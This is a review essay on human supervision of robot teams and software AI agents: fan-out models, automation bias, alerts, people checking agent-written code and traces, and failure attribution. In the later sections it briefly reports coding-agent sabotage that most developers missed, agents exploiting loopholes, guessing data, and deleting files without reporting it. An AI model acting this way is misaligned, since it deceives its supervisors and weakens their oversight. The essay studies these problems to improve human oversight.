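If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of help, the supervisor can help four others while the first one works, which makes five robots in all.

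Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, point out that a robot in trouble often has to wait, either because the supervisor is busy with another robot or because the supervisor has not noticed the problem. They therefore add waiting time:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time)) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the same robots have a fan-out of 60 ÷ 30 + 1, or three.

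The simple formula assumes that the supervisor already knows which robot needs help. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood counted checking all the robots and choosing one as part of interaction time, and expected this step to take longer in larger teams. Suppose helping a robot takes 15 seconds, but the supervisor first spends two seconds looking at each of four robots. The interaction time rises to 23 seconds and the formula gives a fan-out of 3.6, so four robots are too many.

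Neglect time also depends on the supervisor. Olsen and Wood first measured it by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. In practice, people left robots alone for much less time than this. They redirected robots heading for a dead end, and they often set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots to get round obstacles.

In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish between how long a robot can work alone and how long its supervisor thinks it can. In their study, the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, both gave overestimates. In their own model, the actual number falls further below the potential number as the supervisor's estimate of a robot's ability becomes less accurate. A supervisor who underestimates a robot wastes time checking it, and one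 who overestimates it may leave it stuck.

Giving one command to a whole group of robots lets an operator handle more of them, but Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that it also reduces the operator's ability to observe and direct individual robots. An operator could therefore handle many robots and still be bad at spotting one that is misbehaving.

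### Problems that nobody has noticed

Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting time in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. One half-hour session included seven events that required a change of plan, and the other included 13. The researchers compared four displays, each used by three people. The simplest was a table of times, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

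On average, operators took 82 seconds to send a solution after selecting a drone with a problem. Queues added 35 seconds of waiting, and operators apparently failing to notice problems added 264 seconds. These apparent failures accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Including waiting time lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 per cent with the most automated display and by up to 67 per cent with the others.

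The researchers inferred that an operator had not noticed a problem if a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing. An operator who was working out a new route would have looked the same, so the 264 seconds may include time spent thinking. With only three people per display, one unusually slow person could have considerably changed the range of estimates.

One of the displays seems to have made operators perform worse. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended changes to the schedule. In the harder session, operators fixated on these predicted conflicts and spent their spare time trying to perfect the schedule, while drones that already had problems waited. Some of the recommended changes removed one conflict but created another.

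*Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports a more optimistic result about team size. In its simulations of robots surveying an area, a program ordered the human's tasks so that robots could return to working alone sooner. The largest manageable team was always at least as large as the fan-out estimate. But better scheduling mainly shortens queues, which were the smallest source of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. It also cannot help a robot if no person or program has detected its problem.

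Another approach is to make noticing problems one person's job. *HELP* (2026) describes a system for improving robots' skills in which two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator watches the robots and resets them when necessary. If a robot needs help, the floor operator presses a key on a portable keyboard, and a second person takes control remotely. A predictive model can also request a takeover. *HELP* credits the floor operators with a "profound understanding" of how the robots behave, gained by watching them for long periods. This suggests that people can learn useful things about robots by watching them, though floor operators also intervene and can learn from the results.

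### Three robots or six

In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) tested whether warnings help people notice problems. They recruited 22 people, mostly students, but excluded one who chose to watch the robots without helping them. The other 21 supervised groups of three and six robots, with and without warnings, for two and a half minutes each time.

The simulated robots followed winding paths across a map. Every five seconds, the program picked a robot at random and sent it off its path at a 15-degree angle. After moving a centimetre across the screen at that angle, a robot is less than 3 millimetres from its path, so the deviation is easy to overlook at first. Participants could redirect the robot by selecting it in a list beside the map and clicking on its path. If they did not do this within six seconds, the robot either stopped or steered itself back.

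In the trials with warnings, an orange icon appeared in the list beside any robot that had left its path. Participants earned ten points a second for each robot on its path, five for each one off it and none for a robot that had stopped.

With six robots, the median number of stops was two without warnings and zero with them. Participants also took about 2.1 seconds longer to redirect a straying robot without warnings, a long delay when the robot may stop after six seconds. With three robots, they took only about one second longer without warnings, and warnings made no significant difference to the number of stops.

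Warnings raised the score with six robots by about 172 points. That is only about 2 per cent of the 9,000 points the robots would earn by never leaving their paths, so people without warnings still kept the robots working most of the time. A stop can matter much more outside a simulation, for example if a farmer has to cross several fields to restart a machine.

Without warnings, the robots corrected more of their deviations before anyone acted. The median share was 18 per cent with six robots and no warnings, and zero in the other three conditions. The increase came from participants taking longer to act, which gave the robots more time to recover, rather than from any improvement in the robots' ability to recover. A few participants said they had been more willing to let the robots try, while others said they had been too slow.

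Participants also thought the robots were more capable in teams of six than in teams of three, although all the robots ran the same program. One likely reason is that the researchers kept the total number of deviations at about 30 per trial, so each robot strayed about ten times in a team of three but only about five times in a team of six. One participant remarked that the robots seemed to go wrong more often when there were fewer of them.

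The self-corrections may also have contributed. One participant was sometimes slow to spot a straying robot, saw it return to its path unaided and trusted the robots more as a result, so a supervisor's slowness can make the robots seem more competent. But if self-corrections were the main reason, the ratings should have risen mostly in the trials without warnings, where the self-corrections happened. Bahodi and colleagues report an effect of the number of robots but no such interaction with warnings. The lower error rate per robot therefore seems the better explanation, although a sample of 21 could easily miss an interaction.

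If a team has twice as many robots and each errs half as often, the team produces the same number of problems. A supervisor can reasonably think better of each robot, but one who relaxes as a result may underestimate how often the team as a whole needs help.

Some participants became suspicious of a robot that had strayed more than once, and one wanted to stop it altogether. Their suspicion was mistaken because the program chose at random which robots would stray, though in a real fleet repeated deviations might well indicate a worn wheel.

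The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms. A new deviation began every five seconds, so something was wrong much of the time, and the main difficulty was finding the robot that had strayed. Supervisors of reliable robots may wait hours for a problem and have to judge whether anything is wrong at all.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means monitoring automation too little to notice when it goes wrong, usually because the operator trusts it too much. Automation bias is a tendency to accept what automation recommends or does despite evidence against it. Lewis and Sycara explain in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams* (2011) that a complacent operator fails to notice a problem, while a biased one may notice it but still trust the machine. For example, a complacent supervisor might never look at a drone that is circling an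 empty field. A biased one might see only a rock in the drone's camera picture and still accept the software's report of a person.

"Complacency" originally referred to pilots' failure to monitor their aircraft's systems closely enough. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. In the experiment, 40 people used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions and missed some of them. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant in some conditions and alternated between low and high every ten minutes in others.

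After about 20 minutes, people who also had other tasks were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures when its reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A supervisor of several robots faces similar competition, since watching one robot means neglecting the others.

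Researchers have mostly studied automation bias with decision aids, which recommend what a person should do. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), 32 people supervised a drone swarm that searched for targets and recommended whether to collect each one. When the recommendations were more reliable, people accepted more of the good ones but rejected fewer of the bad ones. They did not respond significantly faster or slower.

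If bad advice counts as aberrant behaviour, rejecting it is a hit. More reliable advice thus reduced both hits and false alarms, as would happen if people had only become more reluctant to say that something was wrong. That can be a sensible response when bad advice is rarer. For example, a supervisor might reject 80 per cent of bad recommendations and 20 per cent of good ones when the swarm is right 60 per cent of the time, but only 50 per cent of bad ones and 5 per cent of good ones when it is right 95 per cent of the time. Sensitivity is about the same in both cases. The supervisor is more likely to accept any given bad recommendation from the better swarm, but accepts only two or three bad ones out of every 100 recommendations, compared with eight from the poorer swarm.

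Hussein and colleagues also found that trust helped explain the link between the swarm's reliability and how much people relied on it. Trust had not predicted waiting times in Hamdan and colleagues' experiment, but accepting a recommendation is a more direct sign of reliance than waiting to steer.

### Where supervisors look

Automation does not always reduce people's awareness of what is happening. Lewis and Sycara describe an experiment in which 45 people worked with teams of 4, 8 and 12 simulated rescue robots. Some people steered the robots and searched the camera pictures for victims, while others only searched and the robots followed prerecorded paths. Those who only searched found more victims and marked their positions on the map more accurately. Accuracy declined in both groups as the robot teams grew.

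In a second experiment, 60 pairs of people each worked with 24 robots. Pairs whose robots planned their own paths again found more victims and marked them more accurately, but the time they took at different stages suggested that they were slightly less aware of where each robot was and which way it was facing. Without steering the robots, they may have learned less about them from experience, but they had more time to look at the pictures. This tradeoff was worthwhile for finding victims, but it might not be for noticing that a robot had turned the wrong way.

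Lewis and Sycara had also found that people who switched their attention between robots more often were better at finding victims in live video. They suspected that people missed victims on one robot's camera while attending to another. Frequent switching may have helped, or better searchers may have needed less time with each robot.

The tool *Attune* (2026) records where operators look as they watch several robots. The operators then replay the recording and explain why their gaze moved. Gaze patterns varied between participants, so one supervisor might not notice a movement that alerts another to a problem.

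Supervisors should usually spend more time checking the robots that make more mistakes, but to do this they must know which robots those are. Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, tested 161 students who each supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled vehicles in the drones' photographs as enemy or friendly. Students could accept a label immediately or first look at the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students, one drone's labels were correct only 70 per cent of the time, while the other three drones' labels were always correct.

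Students who received no information about accuracy trusted all four drones about equally and checked them about equally often. Others were told each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every answer. They gave the drone with poor accuracy lower trust ratings, but their decisions were only slightly more accurate. It is unclear which kind of information changed the ratings, and supervisors in the field may not receive either.

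Checking every drone equally is wasteful. If each drone labels ten photographs, the inaccurate one will get about three wrong. A student with time to check only ten photographs would find all of these errors by checking that drone alone, but fewer than one on average by spreading the checks evenly.

Shaw's results support system-wide trust theory, which Capiola and colleagues had used to explain reactions to damaged swarms. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) reports a weaker version of the effect. People searching a simulated building with two aids adjusted their trust to each one's reliability, but the reliability of one also biased their judgement of the other. The bias depended on whether they believed the aids were two people, two similar robots or two different robots. After an obvious mistake, people were also less likely to agree with a human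 teammate than with a robot that had made the same mistake.

### Alerts

Alerts can help supervisors a great deal in noticing problems. Bahodi and colleagues' warnings reduced the number of stops in a team of six. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) also found benefits with a real robot. Twenty people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking whether it had identified objects correctly. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from a program that had learned when to ask for help.

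| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square metres) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by an intervention and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload rating (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With learned alerts, the robot explored significantly more than in either of the other conditions, and participants reported the lowest workload. They found alerts most useful when they were busy checking objects. The difference in success rates is harder to interpret, because an alert counted as successful only if progress followed before the next alert, so fewer alerts left more time for each to succeed.

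An alert can detect only the faults its designers have managed to define. In Bahodi and colleagues' experiment, the same program caused the deviations and issued the warnings, so it did not have to detect which robot had strayed. Jiang and colleagues' fixed rule issued an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds, or if the explored area did not grow for 10 seconds. Neither condition would detect a robot that was rapidly exploring a building it had been told not to enter. The learned alerts would probably miss it too, because the program behind them learned from rewards for exploring more ground.

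Designers could add a rule about forbidden buildings, but only if they anticipated the need for it. Software that learns to recognise trouble from camera images might catch problems that nobody has listed. However, *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of such early warnings, concludes that useful warning of the onset of failure "remains unconfirmed". It argues that a visual monitor has to do better than predictions based on the task, the elapsed time and the robot's recorded movements. Elapsed time can be a surprisingly good predictor, since successful runs often end early while failing ones run longer. A monitor could therefore appear to recognise failures even if its estimate of the risk simply rose with time. Even a monitor that does recognise failures can produce mostly false alerts when failures are rare.

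Alerts also change where people look. More than half of Bahodi and colleagues' participants said that with warnings they used the map mainly to steer robots back. One started by watching the robots but soon found it much easier to watch for warning signs. Another would deal with one warning, return to the list and find that a different robot had strayed. Jiang and colleagues' participants said that alerts reduced the need to watch the robot continuously.

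Watching the list was a sensible strategy in Bahodi and colleagues' experiment, because every deviation produced an icon. On a real search, however, two drones might cover the same strip of forest while both followed their assigned paths exactly. Neither would trigger a warning, so a supervisor who watched only the list would miss the overlap. Bahodi and colleagues did not measure how often people miss problems that trigger no warning. They could do so by omitting the icon for a few deviations and checking whether people who are used to warnings miss more of those deviations than people who have never had any warnings.

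Six participants preferred to rely on the map even when the list showed warnings, and five suggested putting the warnings on the map. That would at least keep supervisors looking at the map, where they might see a problem that triggers no alert.

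## Experiments on people checking the work of software agents

A person supervising a software agent mostly reads text rather than watching robots on a map. The text includes a plan, a trace of the agent's steps, summaries of those steps, and finally an output such as an answer or a changed program. Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser, shows all of these along with screenshots and a live view of the browser. The supervisor can go back to almost any step but seldom has time to look at them all.

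Most experiments on how well people check the work of software agents involve one agent at a time. A team would add at least two problems. The supervisor would have to choose which agent to check, and one agent might fail to pass on information that another needed, as Mitchell and colleagues note.

### Code that passes its checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, began by interviewing 12 people who regularly used generative AI. The interviewees checked its work less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when it had already done well a few times. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only later how little they had checked, in one case when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Interviewees could also be busy without evaluating anything, for instance by sending repeated messages that amounted to "this did not work, fix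 this".

The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person asked a coding agent to write a function for each of six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. Before submitting the code, they had to get it through automatic checks whose contents they could not see. Code with a silent defect passed these checks, but code with a visible failure did not, and a comment explained what was wrong.

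Participants readily noticed the visible failures, which is unsurprising, since they could not continue until the checks passed. Of the 71 silent defects with usable results, they fixed only 28 (39 per cent).

The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. A pass ruled out a visible failure, but correct code and silently defective code both passed every time, so a pass was no evidence for one over the other. One participant still "assumed the solution was correct" after the checks and some test cases had passed. Mitchell and colleagues, citing *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), say that experienced developers often make the same assumption about code that passes its tests.

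Silent defects can also go undetected by the tests that come with much larger programs. To test AI monitors, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) planted 500 silent defects in complete software repositories and confirmed that the existing tests still passed (*What Did the Agent Actually Do?*). One defect makes a program that scores answers accept those with a similar meaning, although the documentation requires an exact match.

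### A missing refund

One of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks was to calculate each club member's total from a list of charges. The correct code adds approved charges, subtracts refunds and ignores cancelled charges. The silent defect made it ignore refunds as well. Suppose a member has one approved charge of £60, and someone tests the code by adding a second item.

| Second item | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
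|---|---|---|
| None | £60 | £60 |
| Cancelled charge of £15 | £60 | £60 |
| Refund of £20 | £40 | £60 |
| Refund of £60 | £0 | £60 |

The first two tests cannot expose the defect, although the second checks a real requirement. Rerunning the task's example or asking the agent to check its own code might not expose it either. Either refund test would expose it, as would reading the line of code that handles refunds.

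A refund test helps only if the person knows what the answer should be. A total of £60 looks ordinary, and someone might assume that the program records refunds elsewhere. The last test makes this mistake less likely, because most people would expect a charge and an equal refund to add up to zero.

Nine of the 12 people given this defect fixed it. Only one of 12 fixed the defect in a timetable task, where the code merged back-to-back classes in the same room, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one class from 9 to 11. The overall rate of 39 per cent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

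### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they have been. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check the work, such as reading code or running tests. Effective oversight is finding and fixing the defect.

There was plenty of behavioural oversight. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did more than run the required checks. The 43 failures happened at different points:

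- In 6, the participant relied on the required checks alone.
- In 23, the participant did only something generic, such as rerunning an existing example.
- In 5, the participant tested a plausible risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
- In 5, the participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.
- In 4, the participant recognised the defect but did not fix it successfully.

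Counting those last four, participants detected about 45 per cent of the silent defects, slightly more than they fixed. Most failures occurred because participants did not work out what to test. But in five cases, they had the right result in front of them and misread it.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51 per cent of silent defects in the second round, up from 28 per cent in the first. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect in 54 per cent of tasks, compared with 31 per cent before. The improvement may reflect experiential knowledge, since people had learned how their own work turned out. It may also reflect practice with the tasks, or suspicion. One participant decided after the first round that there "might be a trap in the questions".

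Programming skill seemed to help too. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, though the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

The paper does not report how often people wrongly suspected correct code, so readers cannot calculate d′ or tell whether the second-round improvement came from better judgement or greater suspicion.

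### Confidence and accuracy

The programmers' confidence gave almost no indication of whether the code worked. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which they left a silent defect unresolved. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked would have been more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the defect they fixed. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's answers with each other, because people used the scale differently.

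Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar problem in a larger sample. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result lacks a required property. In their experiment, 86 programmers judged whether AI-written assertions correctly described short functions. They correctly identified 74 per cent of the correct assertions and 49 per cent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

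If an incorrect assertion counts as aberrant, these programmers had a hit rate of 49 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 26 per cent. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, which is poor, and a criterion of about 0.3, which means they were biased towards accepting assertions.

Explanations in ordinary language did not improve accuracy overall. People were less accurate with poor explanations than with good ones, but they were more confident with poor explanations than with none (4.25 compared with 3.99). When 10 other programmers thought aloud, they often compared parts of the assertion with the function's description. An assertion can pass that comparison and still contain a logical mistake, such as excluding pairs of equal values when it should only avoid comparing an item with itself.

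### Looking for signs of careful checking

Since people's confidence was a poor guide, Dissanayake and colleagues looked for signs of careful checking in the logs and in participants' eye movements and pulse.

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing, 62 per cent compared with 43 per cent, while cursor movement and typing speed did not distinguish the two. They may have spent the pauses reading and thinking. But a person who finds a defect then has to fix it or wait for the agent to do so, so some of the difference may be a result of finding the defect and not a cause.

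The eye-tracking results were inconsistent. Across all participants, gaze settled on a new point about 147 times a minute in successful tasks and 167 times in unsuccessful ones. But among the 16 people who had one success and one failure, it did so about seven more times a minute in the successful task. The overall difference may therefore reflect differences between participants more than changes in how each person looked at the task when they succeeded. Smartwatch measurements, including heart rate and breathing, did not distinguish success from failure.

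Participants fixed half of the silent defects (12 of 24) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time. But if that effect had worn off, people should have returned to the usual rate of about 39 per cent. The second group had only six people, so their low score may be partly chance.

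A warning that people can dismiss may work less well than a failed check that stops them from continuing. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code.

### Long traces and reasonable plans

A programmer can test code, but someone who asks an agent to research a question often has only its answer and trace to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation in three experiments, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

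In the first experiment, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family that visited an aquarium four times a year would save by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them reached the correct answer. Five of ten attempts to collect a set of recipes also failed, mostly because the agent had not scrolled down to the relevant part of a page.

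Participants could correct the agent, so these figures combine its mistakes with people's failure to notice or repair them. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive, and it could also be wrong. One person believed the trace when it listed three items added to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

The second experiment compared three ways of condensing a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written account with links to screenshots, and a specification listing what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. For a museum membership, for example, the agent might have assumed the family would bring no guests. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first experiment.

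| | Flowchart | Written account | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer (minutes) | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.7 |

With the specification, people did better on both wrong and right answers, so they had not just become more suspicious. But each design had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, and those tasks may have differed in difficulty.

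When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. But a reasonable plan can still go wrong in a single step. For example, an agent could follow a sensible plan to find the ticket prices, multiply them by four and compare the result with the price of a pass, but guess one of the prices.

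The steps still helped one participant notice that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, as the task required. Some people felt lost with the specification because it separated the evidence from the order of events. They opened the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the written account.

### Faster and more confident

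Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore linked the specification to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant text and a marked screenshot, and a symbol showed whether the requirement was met, contradicted or unknown. In the third experiment, 12 new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using this interface for four and the original one for the other four.

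Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the original. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. The whole gain came from two correct answers that they rejected with the original interface but accepted with the new one. When participants caught an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original.

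Their confidence changed more. With the original interface, people who wrongly accepted an answer rated their confidence at 3.64 out of 7 on average, while those who rightly accepted one rated it at 5.05. With the new interface, the averages were 4.82 and 4.71, so low confidence was no longer a useful hint that an accepted answer might be wrong.

The symbols may have contributed, because anyone who counted the green ticks was relying mostly on the agent's assessment of its own work. The researchers prepared the symbols by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported meeting still got a tick.

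These results are uncertain because the experiment had only 12 participants. The confidence intervals allow for a substantial gain or loss in accuracy, and for no improvement in the time needed to find errors. The interval for the increase in people's confidence about missed errors only just excludes zero. The experiment gives designers a reason to measure whether people's confidence matches their accuracy, but it does not show that all such checklists mislead people.

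### Can people catch errors by reviewing outputs alone?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, because the errors occur at rates and in patterns that such a review misses. Testing before release cannot make up for this, since agents choose their own actions and nobody can list every possible sequence. Some actions are also hard or impossible to undo. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to assess what an agent is doing while it works.

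The paper cites three sources for its claim about outputs: an experiment on decision aids, a blog post about AI systems that exploit loopholes in their objectives, and a conceptual argument by Passi, one of the paper's co-authors. None of these is a study of people reviewing agents' work. The experiments by Dissanayake and colleagues and by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues provide better evidence, but only for part of the argument.

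The experiments show that people miss many errors when they review finished work. But in the programming experiment, people could have found the billing error from the output alone by testing an equal charge and refund. Most people who missed it had not examined the output in the right way, and watching the agent write the code would probably not have helped them.

Access to the agent's process did not solve the problem either. Participants in the experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues always had the trace. In the second experiment, the display that focused most on the steps had the lowest detection rate. In the third, participants still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface.

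Some errors, however, cannot be seen in the output. A saving calculated from a guessed ticket price looks just like one calculated from the real price, and the researchers in the fruit fly laboratory found their agent's shortcut only by reviewing how it had worked. An agent can also delete someone's files while preparing a report that is correct and does not mention the deletion. Even a careful reading of the trace afterwards would come too late to prevent such damage, which is the strongest reason for checking actions before they happen.

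Neither experiment compared people who saw only the output with people who also saw the trace, or checking during a run with checking afterwards. A direct test of Mitchell and colleagues' claim would need to make both comparisons, using some errors that are visible in the output and some that are not.

Mitchell and colleagues also expect better tools to help but not to suffice, partly because explanations can increase unwarranted trust. The third experiment with Magentic-UI fits that prediction. One of their proposals is to plant known errors in agents' work, so that an organisation can measure how often supervisors catch them under working conditions, which it cannot do from ordinary field reports. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, since people caught between 8 and 75 per cent of silent defects, depending on the task.

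### Supervising several agents

Long and colleagues tested a dashboard for developers who run several coding agents at once. It showed which agents were working, had finished or needed help. Sixteen developers each worked for up to 20 minutes with it and 20 minutes without it. They completed an average of 5.7 out of six tasks with the dashboard and 4.2 without it. They rated their ability to notice when agents had finished or needed them at 6.2 out of 7 with the dashboard, compared with 3.6 without it.

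The developers did not feel significantly more in control, trust the output significantly more or think their interventions worked significantly better. Nine said the dashboard did not affect how easily they could verify the output, four found verification easier with it and three found verification easier without it. The developers did not have to review the code, so the experiment did not measure how accurately they could check it.

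Keeping track of agents by hand had tired the developers but also taught them about the agents' work, because each time they switched windows they had to work out again what that agent was doing and how far it had got. With the dashboard they did this less, and one described "giving up my internal representation". Another said the dashboard made them less likely to ask follow-up questions and inspect the work closely.

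The dashboard drew attention to agents that had finished, asked a question, reported an error or become stuck. An agent that had written the faulty billing code would have appeared as finished. If a second agent then used the code's totals to prepare invoices, it could do its job correctly and still charge people for money the club had refunded. To find the cause, the supervisor would have to trace the wrong amount back through the work of both agents.

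## Expert analysis of logs from failed agent teams

Failure attribution means tracing a team's failure, such as a wrong invoice, to the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. To do this, an analyst reads the full record of the team's work. The task is diagnosis rather than detection, because the analyst already knows that something went wrong.

### The decisive error

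Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistaken action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. An action by agent i at step t is a decisive error if

Z(actual run) = 1 and Z(run with agent i's action at step t corrected) = 0

If several actions qualify, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest.

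Suppose someone asks a team of three agents what two adults will pay for a ferry crossing on Saturday. An adult ticket costs £20 on weekdays and £26 at weekends.

1. The planner tells the searcher to find the adult fare.
2. The searcher opens a price list that shows both fares, and reports £20.
3. The writer doubles this and answers £40. The correct answer is £52.

If the planner had asked for the Saturday fare, the searcher would probably have reported £26, the correct fare. The answer would also have been right if the searcher had reported the weekend fare without being told to. The planner acted first, so its instruction seems to be the decisive error. But another analyst could reasonably say that the instruction was not a mistake, because the searcher could read the original question and a planner need not repeat every detail. In that case the searcher made the decisive error. The two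 analysts differ only on how much detail a planner should give.

When a failure involves two independent mistakes, correcting only one may not fix the answer. If the writer also forgets to double the fare, the team answers £20. Correcting only the searcher gives £26 and correcting only the writer gives £40, both of which are still wrong. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the later actions are also adjusted "to ensure correctness", but then the decisive error is usually the first mistake. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, instead let the run continue from the corrected step, so this failure may have no decisive error.

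### How experts labelled Who&When

In May 2025, Zhang and colleagues released Who&When, a dataset of logs from 184 failures by 127 agent systems. The systems tried to answer real-world questions, often by searching the web. A program assembled 126 of the teams, one for each question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

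Three experts in AI agents first divided the logs equally, and each labelled their own share. They named the agent responsible for the failure, the step and the reason, and marked any case they were unsure about. Each expert marked between 15 and 30 per cent of cases as uncertain. The experts then voted on one another's uncertain cases and discussed those they still disagreed on until everyone was persuaded. Finally, each expert checked another's labels, and they discussed any that looked wrong.

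Analysing the logs took the three experts 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. If an agent had used a browser, the experts had to visit the same websites to find out whether the agent had overlooked the information or the websites did not contain it.

The experts' written instructions do not quite match the formal definition, which is based on the earliest decisive error. The experts were asked to choose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and to "allow for some subjectivity". An expert who thinks misreading a price list is worse than giving a vague instruction would name the searcher, even if correcting the planner's earlier instruction would also have saved the run. The experts had to choose an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. Their labels also rest on judgement, because they did not rerun the teams to see whether a correction would have worked.

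Agreement reached through discussion is weaker evidence than independent agreement. If three experts separately choose the same step from a 30-step log, they were probably responding to something in the log, because random choices would all match only once in 900 times. If they agree after a discussion, they may have found the best explanation together, or two of them may have given way to the third. When the Who&When experts felt sure about a case, the only second opinion came from someone who had already seen the first expert's answer.

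Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the errors. Their best methods identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time. Newer methods have scored higher. In October 2026, Liao and colleagues reported results for a method that traces how errors spread from one step to the next. In the Magentic-One logs, it identified the right agent 74 per cent of the time and the right step 33 per cent of the time. In the other logs, the figures were 67 and 50 per cent. These scores were for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method, but the comparison did not include the strongest current models.

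A score of 50 per cent means the method matched the experts' label half the time. Some mismatches may be defensible, such as naming the planner when the experts named the searcher. *BLADE* (2026) uses a successor dataset, Who&When Pro, in which some failures were injected deliberately. In those cases, the change is known without relying on expert opinion, although the team might have failed anyway for another reason.

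### Complete traces

The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced, but not everything it received. In the ferry example, the missing information could determine which agent was at fault. If the searcher received only the planner's instruction, which didn't say that the trip was on a Saturday, the planner was at fault. If the searcher also received the original question, there is much stronger reason to blame the searcher.

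*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures from outputs alone. It introduces a dataset of 220 failures with complete traces, including the prompts and messages each agent received. The traces come from two agent teams and a single coding agent, whose planning and tool-use modules the paper treats as separate components.

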